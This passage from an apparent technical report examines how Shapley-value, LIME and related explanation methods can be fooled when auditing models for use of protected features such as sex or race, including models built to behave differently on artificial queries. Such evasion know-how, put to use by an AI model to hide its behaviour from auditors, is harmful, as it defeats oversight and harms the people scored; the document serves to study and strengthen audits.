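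Conversely, keeping only large coalitions can miss a feature's effect on small ones. If the score is 1 when at least one of a, b and p is present, p adds 1 to the empty coalition and nothing to any other. Its exact attribution is again 1/3, but an auditor who leaves out the empty coalition gets 0.

The omitted share of the weight grows with the number of features. Coalitions with at most one other feature account for two-thirds of the weight in the three-feature model, but a tenth in a model with 20 features.

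Omitting coalitions can also break the rule that attributions add up to the score minus the baseline. In the first model, a and b also get 0 from the truncated sum, which leaves the whole score of 1 unexplained. This should warn the auditor that something is missing. Kernel SHAP removes the warning because it forces the attributions to add up. The next table adds a fourth feature, c, which the model ignores.

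| Coalition values used | a, b and p, each | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, exact | 0.333 | 0 | 1 |
| Truncated sum, at most one other feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP, one-feature coalitions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP, one- and three-feature coalitions | 0.375 | −0.125 | 1 |

The calculations in the last two rows also use the empty and full coalitions, through the constraint on the total. With one-feature coalitions alone, the irrelevant feature c gets as much credit as p. Adding their complements reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because three features interact. If c were the protected feature, an auditor with a limit of 0.05 would wrongly flag it in both cases.

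The effect of ignoring large interactions depends on the model. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a method that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero. The method's average squared error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's on a decision-tree model for a cancer dataset, but about 35 times OddSHAP's on a neural network that classifies film reviews. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of model the provider uses can't assume that large interactions are negligible.

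Some software also stops partway through an order. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* describes a truncated variant of permutation sampling that assigns zero to the remaining features once the running value is within a tolerance of the total. With a tolerance of 0.02, a protected feature that would have added the last 0.02 gets zero for that order.

Random sampling has no permanent blind spot of this kind. In the product model, p joins last in a third of all orders, so the chance of missing its effect in ten independently sampled orders is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%.

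### Grouping the features

The usual attribution for grouped features is the Owen value. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, it is calculated like the Shapley value, but uses only the orders in which each group's members join one directly after another. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) gives the formula, which in simpler notation is

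Owen(i) = Σ Σ [v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T)] / [m × b × C(m − 1, r) × C(b − 1, t)]

- m is the number of groups, and b is the number of features in i's group.
- Q contains all the features of r other groups, which join whole or not at all.
- T contains t of the other features in i's own group.
- The sums run over every possible Q and T.

Grouping features can save many queries. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, the number of coalition values needed to compute exact Owen values for M features grows only as M² if the groups form a balanced hierarchy. For 20 features, that means a few hundred instead of about a million. The attributions still add up because the members' Owen values sum to their group's Shapley value, according to *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026).

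But the protected feature's share depends on the grouping. In f = a × b × p, where p is the protected feature, p has a Shapley value of 1/3. Its Owen value is 1/4 if it shares a group with a, and 1/2 if a and b form a group and p is on its own. The model and the person are the same in both cases, so an auditor should fix the groups in advance and not let the provider choose them.

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses a graph to decide which features to consider together, so the computation grows only linearly with the number of features. This suits text and images, where neighbouring words or pixels often belong together. A table of loan applicants has no such obvious structure, and an auditor who drew a graph for it would decide in advance which features can interact with sex or race.

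### Differences of about 0.02

The stopping rule also affects whether an auditor can detect a small attribution. The *general usage* guide for shapr, an R package that estimates Shapley values, describes an iterative mode that stops when every attribution's standard deviation is below 0.02 times the range of the attributions. If the attributions run from −0.10 to 0.30, the range is 0.40 and the permitted standard deviation is 0.008. With a limit of 0.01, an irrelevant feature would then exceed the limit in about 21% of explanations. If the range is 1, the permitted standard deviation is 0.02, as large as the difference the auditor is trying to detect.

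An auditor looking for differences of 0.02 should set the tolerance in units of score, not relative to the strongest features. Covert and Lee show that the variance of their unbiased version of Kernel SHAP is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so reducing the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.005 takes sixteen times as many samples.

More samples don't help if the method leaves out the coalitions that matter. If a model contains the term 0.06 × a × b × p, the exact attribution of p from that term is 0.02, but a method that only uses coalitions with at most one other feature will always estimate it as zero.

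## Do Shapley values restricted to realistic inputs resist manipulation?

Several researchers have proposed changing how SHAP fills in missing features, so that the model's answers about impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 35 years of service, count for little or nothing. Leaving out coalitions, by contrast, doesn't make the remaining queries more realistic.

Frye and colleagues tested this approach on US census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it to suppress the importance of sex. The retrained version was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but the ordinary Shapley value of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. Shapley values restricted to realistic inputs were similar for the two versions.

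Unrealistic records can also distort the explanation of a model that has not been manipulated. In another test, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 records with 20 features. 1% of the records were outliers, in which the first five features broke the usual pattern. A detector classified every record correctly, but ordinary Shapley values failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of explanations when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. The Shapley calculation had created outliers of its own by mixing the values of two normal records.

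### Conditional expectations

The best-known alternative averages the model's score over people who share the explained person's values for the features in the coalition:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

For the coalition that contains only 35 years of service, the conditional value is the average score of people with 35 years of service, none of whom is 19. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that conditional and ordinary values agree only when the features are independent. The software paper *shapr* (2025) includes ordinary filling for reference but advises against it because it often gives incorrect conditional values for real data.

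The attributions still add up to the person's score minus the average score. But a feature the model never uses can now get a non-zero attribution.

The auditor has to estimate a separate average for every coalition, often with few or no records that match exactly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) divides the estimation methods into two kinds. One generates plausible values for the missing features and queries the model on the results. The other fits a regression that predicts the model's score from the features in the coalition.

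The regression uses the model's answers only to real records, so the provider never sees an artificial one. With 1,000 reference records, the auditor sends 1,000 queries, plus one for each person whose prediction is to be explained. At 100 queries a day, that takes about ten days, compared with more than five years for a single ordinary explanation of the 20-feature model in the previous section.

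The accuracy of the estimates depends on the data. Olsen and Christensen simulated eight features with correlations from 0 to 0.9, so they knew the true Shapley values. Methods that assumed a bell-shaped distribution did best when that assumption was correct, but became notably worse when it was wrong. TabPFN, a model pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, was the best method in most of their comparisons on simulated and real data, and only slightly worse than the best method in the others. An auditor who doesn't know the distribution would probably do better with a flexible method like TabPFN.

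### Exact averages and rare people

Frye and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs on the data distribution get identical conditional attributions. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, argue that conditional expectations remain open to manipulation even when the auditor calculates them accurately. The two claims are compatible, because Yeh and colleagues allow the models to differ on rare records. They call a value function strongly T-robust if, for any two models f₁ and f₂,

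|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × p(x) ≤ ε for every x implies |v₁(S) − v₂(S)| ≤ T × ε for every S

Here p(x) is the density of the data at x, which is lower for rarer records, so the test allows their scores to change more. Conditional expectations fail this test because a coalition can single out rare people. Suppose a provider applies a different rule to 1% of the population, and scores run from 0 to 1. The average over everyone can move by at most 0.01, but if half of the people who match a coalition belong to that 1%, the coalition's value can move by 0.5.

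Yeh and colleagues' proof is less alarming than their conclusion. In their counterexample, the altered model also gives the explained person a different score, so the explanation ought to change. Any value function that assigns the full coalition the person's actual score fails the definition for people who are rare enough. The more serious risk is to ordinary people. Their scores stay the same, but some of their coalitions match mainly members of a rare group.

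In an experiment on the census data, Yeh and colleagues also retrained a biased model to hide its use of sex on unusual records, while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of test records. The ordinary attribution of sex became negative, and two estimates of the conditional attribution fell by more than half. This is weak evidence against exact conditional values, because one estimate used samples from an approximate density and the other used a regression that the researchers had tampered with. An auditor who fits the regression independently avoids the second problem.

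### Joint baseline Shapley values

In the same experiment, the attribution of sex fell only slightly under the method that Yeh and colleagues propose, the joint baseline Shapley value. It uses

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest)

where x′ is a fixed baseline record, such as the average applicant. An impossible mixture has a density close to zero, so the model's answer to it hardly counts. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their set of axioms, which includes strong T-robustness.

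The auditor has to estimate how common each mixed record is. Yeh and colleagues do this by training a classifier to distinguish real records from masked ones. On a set of images, the training took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for the regression needed for conditional expectations.

The method's weakness is that it explains the score multiplied by the density. The attributions add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), and a feature is guaranteed an attribution of zero only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.5, 30% of applicants are women, and sex is the only feature. With a man as the baseline, a woman's attribution for sex is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.20, although the model's score doesn't depend on sex.

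The opposite error is also possible. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, constructed a model in which the density exactly cancels the effect of the only feature the model uses. A version of the method that averages over many baselines gave that feature zero credit and the unused feature all of it. For an auditor who wants to know why a person got a particular score, the gain in robustness does not seem to justify this error.

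### ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which averages only over a region Z where real data lie. In the form they use in their experiments, the value function is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | (x_S, X_rest) ∈ Z]

With ManifoldShap, the auditor fills in the missing features as in ordinary SHAP, discards the records that fall outside Z, and averages the scores of the rest. Because this check uses only the inputs, the auditor can discard a record before the provider sees it. CAD-Defend also discards queries, but it needs the model's outputs to decide which ones.

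The auditor can define Z by training a classifier on real and artificial records, or by estimating the density and keeping, for example, the densest 99% of records. Density estimates need far more data as the number of features grows. Taufiq and colleagues state that the squared error of kernel density estimation, a standard method, shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)) for n records with d features. Halving this error takes about 2.8 times as many records with two features and 64 times as many with 20.

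The main robustness result holds however a model behaves outside Z, the set of realistic inputs. If two models' scores differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, each coalition's value also differs by at most δ. An attribution averages differences between pairs of these values, so it can change by at most 2δ. The guarantee fails if the auditor's Z includes records that the provider treats as artificial.

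A smaller Z is therefore safer, but ManifoldShap can explain only people inside it. If Z covers 99% of applicants, 100 out of 10,000 get no explanation, and they may well belong to the small groups that most concern the auditor.

Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on 500 records from each of two datasets, COMPAS and Communities and Crime. The manipulated models used only race for inputs inside Z and only irrelevant columns for inputs outside it. Under ordinary, conditional and joint baseline Shapley values, an irrelevant column ranked first more often than race did. Under ManifoldShap, race ranked first for most records, and an irrelevant column never ranked first.

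The set-up favoured ManifoldShap in two ways. The models changed their behaviour exactly at the boundary of the region that ManifoldShap used, and a real auditor would not know that boundary. The irrelevant columns were also noisy copies of race, which put conditional Shapley values at a disadvantage because they share credit between correlated features.

In a simpler test by Taufiq and colleagues, restricting Shapley values to realistic inputs introduced errors even when the model had not been manipulated. The test used two features with a correlation of 0.85, and the model used only the first. Ordinary Shapley values never ranked the unused feature first, but ManifoldShap did so for 4% of records, the joint baseline method for about 20%, and conditional values for more than 30%. When the researchers changed the model outside the region of realistic inputs, the error rate rose to more than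 50% for ordinary Shapley values and to about 10% for ManifoldShap.

### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, keep the ordinary mixtures but give more weight to background records that resemble the explained person:

v(S) = Σ k(z) × f(x_S, z_rest) / Σ k(z), with k(z) = exp(−D(x_rest, z_rest)² / σ²)

- The sums run over the background records z.
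- D is the distance between the person and the record, measured on the features to be filled in.
- σ is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The auditor only has to choose a distance and a bandwidth, not estimate a distribution. Trying another bandwidth takes no new queries, because only the weights change. But the provider still receives the unrealistic records, even if the model's answers to them get little weight.

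The evidence of robustness is experimental. In a test on only ten COMPAS defendants, with a model built to hide its reliance on race, Neighbourhood SHAP gave race a larger share of the attribution than Kernel SHAP did and gave none to an irrelevant column. In a broader test, classifiers were less able to distinguish the queries from real records when the bandwidth was small.

Neighbourhood SHAP's attributions also add up to a different quantity, the person's score minus the average score among similar people. In a model of bicycle rentals, high temperature raised the prediction for a hot day compared with all days, but lowered it compared with similar days. As the neighbourhood narrows, every attribution approaches zero, so a model can pass a fixed limit such as 0.05 merely because the auditor chose a narrow neighbourhood.

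### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Suppose a model f = 0.6a ignores the protected feature p, but a and p are always equal. Both are 1 for half of the population, including the person being explained, and 0 for the other half. In the table, the joint baseline is a person with 0 for both. Z contains only these two combinations, and Neighbourhood SHAP halves a record's weight for each filled-in feature that differs from the explained person's.

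| Method | v(empty) | v(p) | v(a) | v(a and p) | Attribution of a | Attribution of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filling | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Joint baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ManifoldShap | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

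Under conditional expectations, knowing p reveals a, so p alone raises the average score from 0.30 to 0.60, a gain of 0.30. Once a is known, p adds nothing. The attribution of p is the mean of these two contributions, 0.15, which is half of the total credit.

ManifoldShap gives the same result here. Taufiq and colleagues prove that a feature the model doesn't use gets a value of zero if the region Z consists of a separate range for each feature. But a region of that shape can't exclude a 19-year-old with 35 years of service if it allows both 19-year-olds and people with 35 years of service, so the guarantee doesn't hold in the cases where ManifoldShap is most useful. They also found that ManifoldShap behaved much like conditional Shapley values when two features had a correlation of 0.99.

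Ghalebikesabi and colleagues state that all the Shapley axioms still hold for Neighbourhood SHAP. Even so, p gets an attribution of −0.04 in the example, because adding p to a coalition changes the weights of the background records.

Even an imperfect correlation can push the conditional attribution of p above a limit of 0.05. If a and p are each still 1 for half of the population and agree in a share q of records, the attribution is 0.3 × (q − 0.5), which exceeds 0.05 when q is more than two-thirds.

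Whether an auditor should want this depends on the accusation. If *a* is an occupation that only women have, a model that reads *a* harms the same people as one that reads sex, and an auditor couldn't tell the two apart from real applicants' results. Ordinary Shapley values give sex no credit in the first model, while conditional values do, which reveals the proxy. Frye and colleagues defend conditional values because they measure dependence on the information in a feature. But if the provider promised only that the model doesn't read sex, the promise is true despite a conditional attribution of 0.15. Taufiq and colleagues call such attributions misleading.

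*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) replies that giving unused features a value of zero matters little in practice, because most fitted models use every available feature to some degree. This argument is weaker in an audit, because the provider may have left sex out of the model's inputs.

An auditor learns more by calculating both kinds of attribution than by choosing one. If sex gets zero from ordinary filling and 0.15 from conditional filling, the model either uses a proxy or conceals its use of sex. The auditor could try to test which by changing only sex in a record. But when sex and the proxy always agree, every such change produces an unrealistic record, which a dishonest provider may recognise.

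Conditional Shapley values are also least reliable for small groups. Yeh and colleagues explained a record with an extreme value on a feature that the model ignored. With the regression method, that feature still got more credit than the average for the two features the model used, even with 100,000 records. The sampling method reduced its share to near zero, but only with more than 10,000 records. A rare protected characteristic could receive false credit in the same way.

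Human reviewers may not notice that they have the wrong kind of attribution. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including ordinary and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants. None made the participants more accurate, but explanations made them more confident. The study left out manifold methods as too demanding for fast production systems, and it did not test manipulated models.

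### Small changes among real people

Restricting queries to realistic inputs doesn't prevent manipulation if the provider's changes affect real people but cancel out in the averages used to compute the attributions. Suppose the model for the four applicants uses only their group and years of experience, and no two applicants have the same experience. Experience then identifies the applicant, so also knowing their group doesn't change the expected score. The conditional attribution to group is therefore half the difference between the mean score of the applicant's group and the overall mean score.

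| Scores of A, B, C and D | Group 1 mean | First place | Conditional attribution of group for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.88, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.750 | A | +0.00875 |
| 0.88, 0.90, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.715 | B | −0.00875 |
| 0.88, 0.90, 0.62, 0.53 | 0.750 | B | +0.00875 |

In the second row, conditional filling registers the original change, which ordinary Shapley values miss, but both attributions are far below a limit of 0.05. In the third row, the changes also cancel out within each group. B still overtakes A, but the attribution of group is the same as in the first row. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) identifies a more general limitation: many different sets of coalition values produce the same Shapley values. Realistic filling does not remove this limitation, because it changes the coalition values but not the Shapley formula.

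Estimation errors can also be as large as the differences the auditor is looking for. Frye and colleagues used a drug consumption dataset with only ten yes-or-no features, so they could calculate the lowest possible mean squared error, 0.0436. Their regression reached 0.0441. The excess of 0.0005 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 in a coalition's value, as large as the score difference between A and B. Their generative method reached 0.0536, which corresponds to an error of about 0.10. Some of this error averages out across coalitions, but most audits involve more complicated data.

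A misplaced boundary has a similar effect on ManifoldShap. If 5% of the records averaged for a coalition should have been outside Z, and the model scores them 0.4 lower than the rest, the coalition's value falls by 0.02. In a test with 50 features, Taufiq and colleagues found that ManifoldShap ranked the correct feature first for 78.5% to 81% of records, whether the density estimate was crude or exact. But attributions can change by much more than 0.02 without changing which feature ranks first.

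## Does LIME or another explanation method catch what SHAP misses?

Yuan and Dasgupta's list of defences also includes running a different explanation method, such as LIME. A second method helps only if it catches models that the first one misses. Suppose LIME and SHAP each miss 20% of manipulated models. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, only 4% of the models escape both methods. If LIME and SHAP always miss the same models, 20% still escape, and the auditor has spent the extra queries for nothing. In general, the share that escapes both is

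m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is each method's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. With r = 0.5, the share is 12%.

LIME seems to catch only some of the manipulation that SHAP misses. In tests on COMPAS, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) found that models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, while models built to mislead SHAP also misled LIME to varying degrees. SHAP therefore adds more to an audit that relies on LIME than LIME adds to one that relies on SHAP. Rerunning the same method with different settings made no difference. The settings tested were LIME's distance measure, how fast its weights fall, and the number of clusters of background records given to SHAP (5 or 15 instead of 10).

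### How LIME and SHAP differ

*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares LIME and SHAP with IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, without fitting a linear model.

| | LIME | Kernel SHAP | IME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records | Random noise added to every feature | Some features replaced with background values | Some features replaced with values from other records |
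| Weights | Closeness to the person | Size of the coalition | None |
| Total of the attributions | Not fixed | Score minus average | Roughly score minus average |

LIME's noise and SHAP's splicing both create artificial queries, so both methods depend on the model's outputs for those queries. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) points out that training determines a model's behaviour only where real data lie, so a provider can choose the outputs elsewhere. Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments also showed that LIME's queries are easier to recognise than SHAP's.

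LIME may have an advantage because it uses different weights. SHAP averages scores over background records from the whole population, so gains and losses can cancel out, while LIME fits the scores of altered records close to one person. If group membership lowers A's score by 0.02 and raises B's by 0.02, LIME can give attributions of −0.02 for A and +0.02 for B, as long as the model treats most altered versions of each person like the original. However, if the auditor's software submits records one at a time, LIME can't detect a change that appears only when records are submitted in lists. For the smallest change that Yuan and Dasgupta tested, LIME's attribution was as close to zero as SHAP's.

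SHAP has an advantage over LIME here because its attributions add up to a fixed total. An auditor can compare the sum of a person's SHAP attributions with their score in a list, as in the consistency check on the four applicants, but can't do the same with LIME.

### How LIME loses a small effect

LIME may miss an effect of 0.02 even when it is present in the model's answers, partly because of sampling noise. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that when LIME was run 100 times on the same record from a breast cancer dataset, selecting the top five features each time, only three features appeared consistently. *OptiLIME* (2020) attributes this instability mainly to the random choice of altered records.

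Noise in LIME's estimates can hide small effects when the sample is small. If LIME switches a yes-or-no feature off in half of n equally weighted records, the standard error of the feature's coefficient is roughly 2s/√n, where s is the typical error of the linear fit. With s = 0.2, the standard error is 0.013 for 1,000 records and 0.006 for 5,000. An effect of 0.02 is therefore 1.6 standard errors in the smaller sample, which is easy to dismiss as chance, and 3.5 in the larger one.

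LIME's weights can make this worse. *GLIME* (2023) found that LIME was more stable without them when the neighbourhood was small, because a small neighbourhood gives nearly every record a weight close to zero, which increases the influence of the penalty on large coefficients. With ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, the coefficient of the same yes-or-no feature shrinks by the factor W / (W + 4λ), where W is the total weight of the records and λ is the strength of the penalty. With 1,000 records and λ = 1, an average weight of 1 leaves an effect of 0.02 almost unchanged, but an average weight of 0.001 reduces it to 0.004. *GLIME* proposes two modified versions of LIME that were stable with only 200 to 400 samples. They could still miss a small effect, because a method that returns zero every time is also stable.

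The Lasso step, in which LIME chooses its features, can remove a small effect altogether. When the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, Lasso applies a soft threshold t to each coefficient b:

result = sign(b) × max(|b| − t, 0)

With t = 0.03, an effect of 0.30 becomes 0.27, an effect of 0.10 becomes 0.07, and an effect of 0.02 becomes 0. LIME then refits the chosen features without the threshold, which restores the effects of 0.30 and 0.10, but it has already dropped the feature with the 0.02 effect. Adding records makes LIME less likely to keep that feature. With the standard errors above, chance lifts its estimated effect over the threshold in about 21% of runs with 1,000 records and only 4% with 5,000.

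Limiting the number of reported features can remove whatever evidence survives, especially if irrelevant features fill the list. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues looked at why clients the bank had never contacted before did not take out a deposit. Three features about previous contacts were the same for all these clients, so they could not explain any differences between them. Ordinary sampling still often put all three in the top five, leaving two places for other features.

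An auditor interested in one protected feature can avoid the threshold and the limit by using the same records and answers to fit an unpenalised regression that includes every feature. This takes no new queries. The sampling noise remains, so the auditor should repeat the procedure and report how much the results vary.

### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

*SHLIME* tests a method that multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The experiment used COMPAS and models that applied a harmless rule to artificial queries. The researchers varied how well the models recognised these queries, measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. SHAP started to give misleading explanations at an F1 score of about 0.5 and then got gradually worse. LIME remained reliable until about 0.75 and then failed abruptly. The combined method's accuracy, apparently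 the share of explanations that put race first, stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75 and then declined more gently than LIME's.

The evidence is thin. The abstract mentions several combinations, but the results cover only the product, on one dataset. The researchers did not build a model to target the combined method, which they acknowledge rules out a fair comparison with LIME and SHAP alone. The product's advantage is also clearest for models that recognise artificial queries only moderately well, but the models Carmichael and Scheirer tested recognised LIME's queries almost every time.

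Multiplying LIME and SHAP values also understates small effects. In the linear model from earlier, f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1p, both methods give the protected feature p 10% of the total. The products for a, b and p are 0.18, 0.045 and 0.005, so p's share drops to about 2%. If either method gives p zero, the product is also zero, so a provider can hide p by manipulating only one of them. Two negative values give a positive product, which hides the direction of the effect. An auditor should instead keep the two results separate and investigate if either is large.

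### LIME with more realistic queries

*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) changes how LIME generates its queries by using a neural network to produce realistic records. The modified method detected biased behaviour more accurately than ordinary LIME.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three data generators with LIME and SHAP. They made the test harder by training the manipulated models on output from the same generators, and counted how often the protected feature came first in the explanation. The best generator, built from random decision trees, made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit. It did not help on Communities and Crime, where many of the 100 features are closely related, such as population shares that must add up to 1. A generator based on a neural network made LIME less robust. SHAP gained less than LIME, possibly because it still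 mixes the generated values with the person's own. A third method, IME, was the most robust even without a generator, but it is slower.

The auditor needs realistic records to train the generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend a legal right of access to the provider's training data. They say an auditor could flag a model if the deception fails on even a few records. That is true only if the method seldom ranks a protected feature first for honest models, but their robustness test included only manipulated ones. LIME's explanations of ordinary models changed considerably when it used a generator, so a limit chosen for one version may not suit the other.

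CLIME, Shrotri and colleagues' method, requires rules instead of a generator. The auditor writes rules for which records are possible, such as that students are unmarried and under 35, and CLIME samples only records that obey them. The researchers tested it on a manipulated COMPAS model by limiting how many features could differ from real records. With at most two differences, race came first in 60% of the explanations. With five or more, an irrelevant feature came first almost every time, as it did in all 200 explanations from ordinary LIME. For a model with no second decision rule, the top feature hardly changed with this limit, so an auditor can treat such a change as a warning sign.

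The auditor may not need to sample at all when testing records close to a real one. With 20 yes-or-no features, only 211 records (the record itself, 20 with one change and 190 with two) differ from a given record in two features or fewer. Querying them all takes just over two days at 100 queries a day and removes the sampling noise. One of the 211 differs only in the protected feature, so the set includes the paired check from the section on consistency.

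CLIME also estimates an explanation's fidelity, the share of altered records for which the linear model gives the same decision as the audited model. Shrotri and colleagues found an average fidelity of 0.68 for census records of men without a college degree, and 0.98 for the subset with no recorded capital gains or losses. High fidelity doesn't rule out manipulation, because an explanation can accurately describe the rule a model uses for artificial queries. Fidelity also compares only decisions, so a linear model that leaves out an effect of 0.02 can still score close to 1.

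*EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) queries the model with records changed slightly, at right angles to the surface on which the real data lie. The auditor needs labelled training data and must first learn a simplified map of that surface, which took under two minutes for about 2,000 records. Explaining an image then took roughly twice as long as with LIME. On German Credit and Communities and Crime, classifiers distinguished EMaP's queries from real records less accurately than they did LIME's or SHAP's. But Vu and colleagues did not test whether the protected feature reappeared in the explanation of a manipulated model. According to *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, training also does not determine how a model behaves in the directions EMaP uses, so the protection depends on keeping the changes tiny. In the text and image tests, the changes were 0.001 or smaller on features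 scaled from 0 to 1, but a feature such as sex, recorded as 0 or 1, can't change by so little and still describe a real person.

### An audit by a language model

An auditor can also let a language model choose the queries. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a blinded test from November 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited 32 models that predict death or dependency after a stroke. Liu and Yang left eight models unaltered and planted one flaw in each of the other 24. The flaw was either a risk set too low for a subgroup, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an implausible jump in risk at some value of an input such as age. They gave GPT-6 Astra access only to the models' predictions and didn't tell it which models had flaws. They fixed the rules for judging its answers before the first run.

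GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, for a total of 96 runs. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, so it caught the flaw in 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. But it also reported many other problems. A program checked 1,089 of its reports against the models and required most effects to reach 0.25 in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't).

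| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
| Correct only for some patients | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Sixty percent of the reports failed, whereas Liu and Yang had expected 10%. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on unaltered models, so an auditor who treated every reported problem as an alarm would have flagged all 21. Checking only the first problem in each list would have worked much better, flagging at least 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models and 6 of the 24 on unaltered ones. Those six may reflect real oddities in the models.

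The missed flaw was the smallest of the reversals, but it was still large by the standards of the four applicants. It changed the log-odds of the patients it affected by an average of 0.58, or about 14 percentage points for someone with a 50% risk. The difference of 0.02 between A and B corresponds to about 0.08 in log-odds. GPT-6 Astra did report effects of that size. The jumps it reported that were real but too small to pass had a median of 0.15, and one in eight was below 0.05. It can evidently measure small effects, but the long lists suggest it can't reliably pick out the ones that matter.

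Most of the reports concerned tree-based models, whose predictions naturally move in small jumps. In *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study on simulated neural networks, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without such a relationship, though the study counted only effects of at least 0.5 as false alarms. Queries alone worked as well as access to the networks' weights.

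Neither study involved a provider trying to hide something. The planted flaws affected real and artificial records alike, and GPT-6 Astra made up its own patients, so a model that answers artificial queries differently could mislead both GPT-6 Astra and LIME. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script written to find them caught all 24 flaws. An auditor who knows which protected feature to test would probably do better with a script. A language model could still help by suggesting groups or combinations of features that the auditor hadn't considered, as long as a program checks each suggestion with fresh queries.

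### Who chooses the method

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, doubt that any explanation method can settle a dispute. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Each method measures something different, and nothing in the model or the data establishes which one is correct. A bank that has to explain a refused loan can therefore choose, from many defensible explanations, one that the applicant can't use against it.

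Their examples show how much an explanation can change with the choice of method, model or background data. They explained one person's income prediction with four methods. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first of 12 features, while another method ranked the ninth highest. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP explained the two models differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. Changing the background data from the whole population to one group moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. These differences can arise without a manipulated model, so a search for manipulation would find nothing.

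The auditor can choose the method, settings and background data before seeing any results, and Bordt and colleagues largely accept this. They object to explanations that the provider produces, and they advise an examiner with query access to ignore those and design their own tests, such as comparing decisions between groups. Some of these tests may resemble explanation methods, but Bordt and colleagues care that the examiner designs and runs them.

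Fixing the method in advance answers only part of the argument, because the provider still chooses the model and can pick whichever of two equally accurate ones has the more convenient attributions. The auditor's choice also doesn't make the chosen method the correct one. In the linear example, LIME gives p 0.1 and SHAP gives it 0.05. Both are right by their own definitions, so a disagreement between methods is not by itself a sign of manipulation. The plan should state what each method measures and what size of result would count as a failure.

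If the auditor publishes its plan before the audit, the provider can prepare for the methods in it. The auditor can instead deposit the plan with a third party and reveal it after the audit, which also shows that the auditor didn't pick the most damaging method after seeing the results.

### False alarms from several methods

Adding explanation methods raises the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider. If k independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k, or about 14% for three tests and 23% for five.

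Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With three methods, a result counts only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme when the feature has no effect, is at most 0.0167. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the methods' errors are related. Holm's method gives the same protection and can detect more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If SHAP, LIME and IME gave p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.20, Bonferroni's correction would accept only SHAP's result, while Holm's method would also accept LIME's.

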